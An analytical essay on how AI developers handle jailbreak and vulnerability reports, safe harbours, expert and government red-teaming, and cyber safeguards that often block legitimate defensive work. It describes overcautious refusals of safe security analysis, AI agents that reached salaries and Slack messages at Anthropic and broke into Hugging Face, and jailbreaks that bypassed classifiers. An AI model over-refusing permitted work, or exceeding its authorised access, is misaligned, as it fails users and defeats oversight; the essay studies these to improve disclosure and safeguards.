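Developers have set up separate reporting channels for jailbreaks and for flaws such as a broken login page, because different people need to handle them. On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne and directed everyone to its public bug bounty there. The bounty covers infrastructure and code, and researchers send jailbreaks to a separate email address. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* also provides a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats.

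OpenAI runs a Security Bug Bounty for conventional vulnerabilities and a Safety Bug Bounty for other problems that could cause real harm. OpenAI's staff may move reports between the two programmes, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* notes, so researchers don't have to classify a borderline flaw correctly. The top safety award, $7,500, goes to serious, consistently reproducible problems, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

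Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It covers attacks that make an AI product take a harmful action or leak someone's data. Complaints about a model's written output go through the product's feedback button instead. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants similarly excludes attacks that affect only the attacker.

| Channel | Accepts | Leaves out | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
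| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks and other model output; social engineering; denial of service | Varies; $100 in some minor cases |
| Anthropic jailbreak form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Ordinary software flaws | None stated |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection that reliably hijacks an agent; other harmful agent actions | General jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 |
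| Google AI programme (2025 terms) | Harmful actions and data leaks | Jailbreaks and other content problems | Up to $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty (2025 terms) | Security flaws that affect other users | Attacks that affect only the attacker | Up to $30,000 |

All four companies exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their standing public bounties. Anyone can produce endless variations of them for free, so paying for each would create the same incentive that filled curl's inbox with junk reports. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that OpenAI also excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known.

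OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Requiring such steps makes reports easier to act on, but it also favours flaws that resemble software bugs over model weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to fix, which are arguably what developers most need to hear about.

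It is unclear where prompt injection fits in Anthropic's scheme, and the bounty's rules don't name it. A researcher who uses a hidden instruction to make Claude Code run a command without the user's approval has bypassed a permission check, which the bounty covers. The researcher has also done adversarial testing of a model, which Anthropic's website policy excludes.

### What Anthropic asks of bounty hunters

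Anthropic wants reports that its staff can reproduce, and each should cover one vulnerability unless the researcher has to combine several to show the harm. Researchers must create their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to every request. This lets Anthropic's monitoring staff tell a registered researcher from an intruder.

The rules also require researchers to validate every vulnerability themselves and supply a working proof of concept. Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports from AI or automated scanners as "Not Applicable". Researchers can still use AI to find and write up a flaw, as long as the flaw is real and the proof of concept works.

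When Anthropic receives reports of flaws, it wants the finder to check them. This is a higher standard than it applies to the many reports it sends maintainers without an outside review, though some of those maintainers asked for raw findings.

Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw, and it pays only once for vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. As more researchers independently find the same flaws, more of them will do valid work without being paid. Products in beta or research preview count as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably lowers the reward when they have had the least outside testing.

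Two clauses in Anthropic's rules are hard to reconcile. Under one, Anthropic decides case by case whether to pay for a public zero-day (a flaw that people knew about before a fix existed) if its official patch is less than seven days old. The other excludes widely publicised zero-days whose patch is less than 30 days old. A researcher who reports a widely publicised zero-day ten days after the patch can't tell from the rules whether it qualifies.

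Of Anthropic's bounty rules, those on secrecy differ most from how it acts when it reports flaws to others. A researcher may not reveal even the existence of a flaw until Anthropic agrees in writing. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, and it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. But the bounty's own rules set no deadline for giving permission, and instead refer researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. Anthropic gives maintainers a deadline when it sends them reviewed reports, but a researcher who follows the bounty's rules gives up much of the threat of publication that Schneier considered essential. Microsoft's bounty terms also require secrecy until a fix is out, whereas Google asks for reasonable notice.

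### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral is a months-old startup that sells AI-driven security tools to companies and the US government. Its founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office in the Trump administration. On 26 October 2026, The Washington Post reported on a draft in which Cathedral described getting into Anthropic's internal systems.

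Cathedral's AI agents used vulnerabilities in commercial software that Anthropic had bought for administrative and sales work. In less than 12 hours, they found ways to reach meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Post's story.

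The 12-hour figure somewhat overstates the agents' speed. Anthropic says Cathedral had already spent several days unsuccessfully trying to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part of the work.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. They reached business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records, but not users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes the company as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence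 that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic also informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

The two companies disagree more about whether Cathedral followed the rules than about what happened. Cathedral says it worked within Anthropic's disclosure programme, reported its findings to Anthropic and the software suppliers, and accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic accuses it of breaking the bounty's rules, not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and exaggerating what the findings mean for national security.

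Both companies had an interest in how the story was reported. Cathedral has raised $160 million from investors, and breaking into a leading AI developer is good advertising for a security company. Yildirim reports that Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic. Anthropic was less than a month from selling shares to the public. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that many companies struggle with outside applications that connect to their systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

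Whether Cathedral stayed within the programme depends partly on which document one reads. Anthropic's website policy excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, and directs researchers to follow that party's own disclosure rules. The old HackerOne programme contained the same exclusion, but Anthropic did not carry that sentence over into the bounty's rules when it moved reports there in May. The bounty's rules refer to "Anthropic's systems" and "our infrastructure and code", and offer a discretionary $100 for vulnerabilities that third parties fix with Anthropic's coordination.

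A researcher could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants reports of flaws in its suppliers' products. But inviting researchers to report a flaw doesn't permit them to use it to enter the human resources system. Anthropic also can't authorise an attack on a supplier's servers, because its promise not to sue doesn't bind the supplier.

The rules on notifying suppliers also conflict. The bounty forbids telling any third party about a flaw before Anthropic confirms in writing. Under the website policy, researchers who find a flaw in a supplier's product should report it through the supplier's own disclosure process. Anthropic probably doesn't want researchers to keep a flaw from the only company that can fix it. The bounty does allow them to report "similar vulnerabilities" in other organisations' services, but Anthropic could easily state outright that they may tell the supplier.

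The limits on what researchers may do with a flaw are clearer. They may exploit it only as far as needed to prove it exists. They must not keep any data or intentionally read communications, and they must report any data they reach by accident. Reaching salaries, transcripts and chat messages seems to go further than proving a single flaw requires, but Cathedral may have been demonstrating several flaws and may have opened very little in each place. Outsiders can't judge this without a public log of what the agents opened. If Anthropic's accusation of incomplete reporting is true, unclear scope would not excuse it.

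Agents make these limits harder to apply. A human tester who finds a flaw that gives access can stop and write a report. An agent instructed to look for sensitive information may exploit several more flaws before anyone checks on it. The bounty's rules don't cover how researchers should supervise agents. If they had required a stopping point and a complete log, Cathedral could have proved its restraint and Anthropic could have checked the claim.

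### Protection from lawsuits and account bans

Under the bounty's safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules in good faith. Whether a researcher has done so is left to Anthropic's "sole determination". That uncertainty may deter a student or freelance researcher from testing at all, though a well-funded company such as Cathedral can tolerate it.

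The problem is worse for AI models than for most open-source software. Anyone can download curl and attack their own copy without needing permission. To test Claude or ChatGPT, a researcher has to use the company's servers under its terms of service, and the company can close the account without going to court. A researcher who loses an account may be unable to finish the work and may also lose any verified access to less restricted models.

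In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that terms of service written to stop misuse also discourage independent safety research, and that developers' own research access programmes let companies choose who examines them. They proposed that developers commit to two safe harbours. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, as long as the researcher followed established disclosure practice. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, for example by having an independent body such as a university vet the researchers or by giving them a fair appeal after a suspension.

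Developers have reasons to hesitate before promising researchers protection, especially from account suspension. Somebody testing a jailbreak for research sends the same messages as somebody who wants the harmful answer. If a company promised never to suspend researchers, attackers would claim to be researchers. Anthropic also makes its legal promise subject to applicable law and excludes people under US sanctions. Vetting researchers in advance addresses much of the concern about impostors, but it takes staff time and brings back the gatekeeping that Longpre and colleagues objected to.

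The bounty only partly meets their proposals. Its safe harbour covers legal action but does not mention account suspension. It applies to research that follows the policy, which puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak is protected. HackerOne email addresses and named requests already identify who is testing, so they could be a basis for account protection.

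HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, to refrain from legal action and to waive terms of service that would forbid the testing. It builds on HackerOne's older "gold standard" safe harbour for ordinary security research. On 7 May, HackerOne's record for Anthropic's old programme still listed the gold standard, but the field for the AI version was empty. Both fields were empty in the record for Anthropic's new bounty. The empty fields don't prove that Anthropic rejected either standard, and the new bounty has its own safe-harbour clause, but researchers can't assume that HackerOne's wider protection applies.

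### Flaws that several developers share

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, because developers train their models on similar text with similar methods. Anthropic asks anyone who finds such a flaw to send a separate report to each affected company. The researcher then has to find several reporting channels, some of which exclude jailbreaks, and agree to several sets of conditions. The first developer to publish the flaw also exposes the other developers' users, as happens with flaws in shared code.

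*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard report format, and developers would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs. A coordination centre, with roughly the role CERT/CC has for software, would pass each report to every developer it might concern.

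Companies have some reason to be cautious about such a centre. A collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and any developer that fixed a flaw slowly would depend on its competitors to keep the flaw secret. Sharing each report only with the companies it affects would reduce both risks.

Anthropic argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an undated page from earlier in this debate, that developers needed a way to disclose significant risks and remedies to one another, and said it was piloting one with other AI labs. The page did not name the labs or describe any results. Researchers who want to warn several companies still have to contact each of them.

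The same difficulty arises with software that connects models to other systems. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data, and many companies have since built products on it. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, November 2026) reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of vulnerabilities in such products. In controlled experiments, its researchers bypassed security checks in Amazon Web Services software and found ways that flaws in AI tools could expose private networks. They did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

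Vendors had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities that Alt Security had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately had not been fixed. The researchers may have waited for a fix before going public, so this difference doesn't show that publicity produced the fixes. Anthropic can improve the standard, but vendors such as Amazon have to repair their own products, and the backlog shows how slowly a large batch of reports can move as a result.

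### Tests by invited experts and government institutes

Developers pay for jailbreaks in private programmes with a narrow target. Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with weapons of mass destruction. The test ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It kept the programme invitation-only so that staff could respond quickly to each submission.

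OpenAI has run similar contests. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), open from 23 April to 22 June, required answers to five biology questions. The first complete success earned $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

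A precise target solves some of the problems of ordinary jailbreak reports. The questions are fixed, so there is little dispute about whether a researcher has succeeded. In the GPT-5.5 contest, the prompt also had to work from a fresh conversation, which makes it easier to reproduce. But the contest covered only the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and a jailbreak that failed there might work elsewhere. If nobody wins such a contest, the safeguard may be strong, or the best attackers may not have thought $25,000 was worth their time.

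Government testers have had deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Both tested several versions of the classifiers before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and testing continued afterward. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected, internal documents about how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' live scores. The teams talked every day at critical times.

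The testers found several ways past the safeguards, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses and improved its detection of others. In one case it restructured its safeguards, because a patch for the reported attack would have left related ones open. Such a redesign is the closest a developer comes to fixing the root cause of a jailbreak. It was probably easier with testers who understood the design than it would have been with a stranger's report of a single prompt.

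This is Anthropic's own account of a voluntary arrangement, and it contains no figures for how long each attack took to develop or how well the new safeguards resisted those attacks. The testers also had unusual access, so their results are hard to compare with what an ordinary attacker could achieve. An outsider without the classifier scores would probably need longer, although keeping the design secret won't stop a patient attacker forever.

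The UK institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in April 2026. According to the model's system card, OpenAI's published account of its safety testing, the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final result because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

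Six hours of expert work is a low barrier for a criminal group or a government, though it would still stop many casual attackers. The lack of a retest matters at least as much. When a curl maintainer fixes a bug, the reporter can rerun the original test to check the fix. OpenAI's changes may have worked well, but the people best placed to confirm this were unable to.

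## Deciding which security requests a model should block

The UK institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is evidence about how well a cyber safeguard stops attackers. A safeguard can also fail by blocking defenders, and jailbreak testing doesn't measure such failures. How often they happen depends on which requests the developer chooses to block, which control enforces that choice, and how few of the people asking are attackers.

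### Sorting the requests

Defenders and attackers can send a model the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might ask to fix a program and a criminal to break into it. Developers therefore sort security requests partly by how much an answer would help each group.

Anthropic published a detailed version of this sorting in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time.

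| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block |
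| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, denial of service, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |

The prohibited category includes evading detection and moving data out of a network. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise both, but it blocks them because attackers benefit far more.

The rule for vulnerability finding is the hardest to apply. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could find, but not those that only top experts could. A request to search a file looks the same in both cases, and nobody knows how subtle the flaw is until the search is over. The range of flaws the model should find also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

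For two later models, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives a simpler rule. Users can scan source code for vulnerabilities, but scanning a binary (a compiled program) may trigger the cyber filter. The rule is probably a rough test of whose software it is, since an outsider often has only the binary. The test fails for open-source projects because attackers can read the code as easily as maintainers can.

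OpenAI's rules depend more on permission. It forbids "cyber abuse", which includes dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation, and reserves exploit development and penetration testing for approved users. The standard release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model when it came out in September 2026, refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

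Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists don't make clear whether an analyst can examine malware with an ordinary account. In July, Anthropic called reverse-engineering malware benign. By October, its *Cyber Verification Program* listed malware analysis among the tasks for the lowest tier of verified access. OpenAI also puts malware analysis in a tier that requires approval.

Anthropic also seems to have narrowed what it prohibits, at least for people it has vetted. Its July list of prohibited activity included all malware development and evasion of antivirus software. The October list of activity it bars in every tier includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, but omits malware development and antivirus evasion. The October list isn't complete, but approved red teams, which imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences, may now develop offensive tools.

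Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that developers should judge a request by what the answer would do and ignore the user's stated intent. They rate each request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could cause, how much expertise the answer demonstrates, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

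Their main example is a series of increasingly dangerous requests. Scanning a private codebase for unused imports contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing an exploit for each flaw is the main technical work. If the model also finds exposed targets online and runs the exploits against them, it has carried out almost the entire attack.

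Stated intent is a poor guide because attackers can lie, but it still affects how models respond. Linder and colleagues asked three frontier models to search cloud storage for passwords, download them and delete the logs. All three refused when the request had one preamble and complied when the same request had another. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that judging requests by their content can also fail, because an attacker can split an operation into small requests that each look harmless. Developers therefore also need a control that evaluates requests together.

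### Choosing where to put the control

A developer can train the model to refuse, check traffic with a separate classifier, send suspicious requests to a weaker model, or monitor each account's activity over time. Most large developers combine these methods.

| Control | What it can detect | What it misses | Whom its mistakes affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Harmful aims that show in the conversation | Good cover stories; attacks split into steps | Defenders who use attackers' vocabulary |
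| Classifier | Suspicious content in requests, files and answers | Disguised wording; aims that no single request reveals | People whose files contain malware or exploit code |
| Switch to a weaker model | Nothing itself; it acts on a classifier's flag | Harm that the weaker model can still do | Defenders with problems too hard for the weaker model |
| Account monitoring | Patterns across many requests | Attackers who spread their work over several accounts | Colleagues, and the user's unrelated work |

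Changing a trained refusal usually takes more training. A classifier is easier to adjust, because the developer can set how suspicious a request has to look before the classifier blocks it. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious.

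Classifiers now block nearly all the security requests that are refused. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed models, which outsiders can use only through a provider's service, on security tasks and recorded 5,614 refusals. The providers' filters and automatic model switches caused 99.5% of them, and the models themselves declined the other 28.

The timing of a block also matters, because a late one wastes a defender's time and may not stop an attacker. GPT-6 Astra's filter nearly always acted immediately, while Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before a refusal. In twelve cases, Opus 4.8 or another older model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit before the refusal.

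Sending a flagged request to a weaker model makes a wrong block less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic sends flagged security requests from Fable and Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar practice in Codex, where OpenAI sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2 in early 2026. After a switch, a Claude conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and it may then switch again because the flagged text is still there. Companies that use Claude through its API get automatic switching only if they set it up.

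The weaker model's answer may also be worse. Saebo and colleagues found that, on the safe requests each model accepted, Opus 5.5 succeeded 78.1% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 60.3% of the time. The two models accepted different requests, so the gap is only a rough measure of what a user loses with the weaker model.

Account monitoring can catch an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces, but it affects more innocent users than other safeguards do. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a company that builds on OpenAI's API can temporarily lose access for all its users if it hasn't given each one a separate identifier. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that a high volume of risky-looking requests could trigger extra checks on all of an account's requests, including those unrelated to security.

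OpenAI has since combined account monitoring with trained refusals. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). Most users avoid the stricter boundary, but a researcher flagged by mistake will have more legitimate requests refused.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

If attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be legitimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would block 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. If the developer could cut the rate of wrong blocks to 0.2% without missing any more attacks, the classifier would block 1,998 legitimate requests.

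| | 2% wrongly blocked | 0.2% wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious requests blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Malicious requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 4.5% | 32.2% |

The first classifier blocks about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Even after a tenfold improvement, two out of three blocks are mistakes.

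A developer can rarely make such an improvement just by changing the threshold, because a looser setting also lets more attacks through. Suppose the setting that wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate requests catches only 70% of malicious ones. It lets through 17,982 more legitimate requests and 250 more malicious ones, or about one malicious request for every 72 legitimate ones. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much additional harm the model's help enables per malicious request, on average.

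An average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. Someone who sends 50 security requests a day, each with a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, will have at least one blocked on 64% of days if the errors are independent. In practice the errors cluster, so a malware analyst may be blocked constantly while most web developers never are.

Attackers can also reword a malicious request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Account monitoring helps because it can detect the failed attempts.

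The base rate also makes developers' published averages hard to interpret. Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* quotes Anthropic as saying at Fable 5's launch that it redirects "less than 5% of sessions". That figure includes redirects for biology and other restricted topics, and its denominator includes sessions from people who never do security work. It also doesn't measure how many of the redirected sessions were harmless.

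### Experiments on refused defensive work

Researchers have measured how often models wrongly refuse security requests for several years. Meta's 2024 benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, measured a "false refusal rate" on synthetic tasks, as Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) note in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. To get evidence from real defenders, they analysed 2,390 exchanges with three models from 2024. The exchanges came from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers.

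By one count, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, a model with downloadable weights, 6.6%. The models most often refused requests for system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%), and refused none for log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

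Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have included these statements more often when asking for something sensitive, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and kept the tasks the same.

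The measured refusal rates are probably too high. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful explanation of a malware sample. In a sample of 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%.

Some of the refusals would also be consistent with current rules. One student asked for a tool to try default passwords on every web application in a network. The request was legitimate in the competition, but Anthropic now classes such credential attacks as high-risk dual use. The study provides stronger evidence that wording affects refusals than it does for any estimate of how much defensive work models wrongly refuse.

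*CyberDualEval*, published in November 2026, tested current models. Saebo and colleagues collected 430 tasks from known vulnerabilities and hacking competitions and turned each into three requests: find and explain the flaw in the source code, write a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and write an exploit. Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working attack, from 1 (it only triggers the bug) to 4 (it is practically a finished attack).

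The researchers treated all 430 requests for analysis as safe, along with the 157 proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2. The other 703 requests counted as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

These five models also refused all the low-level proofs of concept, so much of what the benchmark counts as over-refusal comes from a stricter rule rather than classifier mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refused only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, which means it followed OpenAI's published rule almost exactly. Objections to its other refusals are therefore objections to the rule itself.

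Opus 5.5 has a different problem, which is that it refused about half of the 430 safe requests to find and explain a flaw in source code, something Anthropic says users can still do with this model. It accepted 37.6% of all the safe requests, or about 221, and these must all have been for this kind of analysis because it refused every request for a proof of concept. The benchmark overstates the effect on users because it stopped at each automatic switch to a weaker model and counted it as a refusal, whereas users of Anthropic's own apps would by default have received the weaker model's answer.

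Another inconsistency was that Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. A safeguard should refuse the higher-risk ones more often.

Explaining the purpose of a safe request does little to get it accepted. On a set of 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of the safe requests without context, and between 37.0% and 50.7% when they included a realistic explanation, such as working for a security team or testing a client's systems. Three of the other four models tested barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to carry out risky requests, so an attacker could benefit from giving it a false explanation.

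Experts don't fully agree on where the line between safe and risky falls. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings for the same proof of concept, the two ratings fell on different sides of that line in more than one in six cases, so no classifier can satisfy everyone there.

Developers reveal little about their error rates on security requests. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says the model avoids unnecessary refusals better than its predecessor, but it gives no number and covers harmful requests of all kinds. Anthropic's billing rule is more informative. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, but only in the categories where its false positive rates (how often it blocks legitimate requests) were lowest in September 2026: biology, attempts to copy a model's reasoning, and the development of frontier language models. Cybersecurity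 is not among them, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells people who do even routine security work to expect "high fallback rates".

### What practitioners report

In May 2026 AppSec Santa, a one-person security publication, described asking Claude Code to help analyse a worm hidden in a hijacked version of a tool from the password manager Bitwarden. The worm searched victims' computers for the login tokens of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code. Claude Code blocked the question and linked to Anthropic's verification programme. The author applied at noon, received approval at 3:27 p.m., asked again and got a full technical explanation. The author reconstructed the published prompt from memory, but the episode suggests that Claude Code answered the second time because the account had been approved.

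Other blocks had less to do with attacks. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), an April blog post, reports that safeguards blocked a harmless question to Claude Code about new options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. If its account is accurate, the safeguards also failed to stop Claude Code from writing ransomware after Anthropic verified the author. Anthropic prohibits this even for verified users.

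In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the blogger van de Meer (2026) reported on 26 September that a Claude Code session had switched from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, although van de Meer hadn't intended to do anything offensive. Something the model had read may have triggered the filter. According to the on-screen notice, Opus 5.5's stronger safeguards "can sometimes flag non-cybersecurity work".

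The most serious case came during a real attack in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions with commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

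Hugging Face didn't name the providers. Anthropic's July list of benign work includes both log analysis and incident response, so by that standard blocking either would be a false positive. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that when responding to an incident, you "can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads." Delangue's business depends on open models, but Hugging Face says in its technical account that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

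These anecdotes can't provide an error rate, because people seldom write about the times their tools worked and never see the attacks that the same filter stopped. Anecdotes can show that a particular failure occurs and describe its consequences. The Hugging Face case does this best, because the team described what it had submitted, why the filters blocked it and how it finished the job. Practitioners who are blocked don't always oppose blocking. Both van de Meer and AppSec Santa's author thought Anthropic was right to have the safeguard that had stopped them.

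### How feedback travels

A practitioner whose request is wrongly blocked can report it from inside the product. Claude Code and Codex have a feedback command, and other Claude products have a feedback button. OpenAI says a thumbs-down on a response helps improve its systems but doesn't immediately lift extra checks on an account. For repeated blocks, it asks users to send its support staff the exact message, the time, the model and a short description of the task without sensitive details.

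Users can appeal if they lose access or fail to get it. OpenAI's API customers can contact support if they need access back before a seven-day restriction ends. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* offers a form for people whose verification Anthropic refused or whose legitimate work is still blocked after approval, and Anthropic expects to make both mistakes.

Companies also consult outsiders about what to block. Anthropic has been drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it asked the public to comment on both the scale and how Anthropic sorts requests. Large partners probably have more influence on these decisions than freelance researchers who send comments through a feedback button.

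Users can't easily write a useful report about a block without knowing what caused it. Anthropic's notices give the category, such as "cyber", but the cause may be anywhere in the files or web pages that the model has read. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complained of a warning that didn't identify the prompt responsible. Its author builds ordinary business software and didn't know what to avoid in future. AI developers have some reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would also help attackers rephrase their requests.

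### Whether feedback changes the safeguards

In the clearest example of outside feedback changing a filter, the filter became stricter. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

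Complaints about wrong blocks have led to other kinds of change. After a backlash at Fable 5's launch, Anthropic promised to show users when it switched models, according to Constellation Research. That made the blocks visible but no less frequent. After the July break-in, OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. This should help Hugging Face in its next incident, but it won't help other victims that haven't applied.

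The only documented change that clearly reduced wrong blocks was OpenAI's withdrawal of a Codex update. According to *Guardian False Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, the update began treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Undoing a recent mistake that affected many programmers is easier than loosening a long-standing rule for a small number of security specialists.

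In early 2026 OpenAI recognised that its trusted-user programme wouldn't suit everyone and said it would replace account-level checks with request-level checks "in most cases". Its later pages for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Cyber still describe account-level checks and suspensions. These may affect fewer people than before, but OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether they do.

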